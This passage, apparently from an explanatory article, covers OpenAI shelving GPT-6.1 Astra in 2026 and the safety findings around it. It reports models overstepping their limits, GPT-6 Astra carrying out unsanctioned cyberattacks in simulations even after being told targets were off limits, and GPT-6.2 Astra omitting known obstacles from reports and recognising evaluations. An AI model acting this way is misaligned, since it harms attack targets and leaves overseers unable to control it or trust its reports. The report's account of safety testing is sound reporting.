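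Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had become less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task became difficult, and that Jain described a trade-off between persistence and unauthorised behaviour. The long-running model had shown the same trade-off, since the persistence that made it useful also led it to exceed its limits.

OpenAI held back a more persistent model because of deception and overreach. It had promised this sort of decision after the sycophancy episode in 2025, when it released a model that its testers had found slightly off. The 2025 reforms may not have caused the decision, since OpenAI was by then also under scrutiny for several security incidents, which would have made a bad release more damaging.

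Customers can confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, but the reasons come from OpenAI. Free Press Journal notes that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report didn't name. The main outside evidence is about GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned cyberattacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra sometimes continued even after testers told it the targets were off limits. The institute tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that it may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation.

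OpenAI had reported the opposite, that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both results could be correct, because a model might respect its limits in ordinary work but exceed them in a simulated attack. A developer that relied on its own tests would have seen only the improvement.

OpenAI shelved only one model in the 6.1 family. It released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model, on 29 September, the day after news of the shelving. Around the same time, it paused training of its most capable models because of a separate incident involving a research model. It says it resumed training on 1 October.

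On 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI said the new model followed users' directions more closely when producing documents and spreadsheets, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report on the release, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a critical commentary on the card, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work.

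That is close to one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The quoted comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still report its work more honestly than GPT-6.1 would have. The system card also notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, which makes good scores harder to trust. According to the commentary, evaluations will probably become more misleading over time, so similar scores are a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

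OpenAI has also left part of the trade-off to the companies that build products on the model. When a user's request is unclear, GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for the user to agree, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI advises developers to state which decisions need the user's input. Its suggested prompts tell the model to keep working on reasonable, reversible assumptions, but to check before doing anything it can't undo. A company that built a selling agent this way would still have to decide whether accepting an offer counts as reversible, since the camera seller could have cancelled but would have risked a bad rating.
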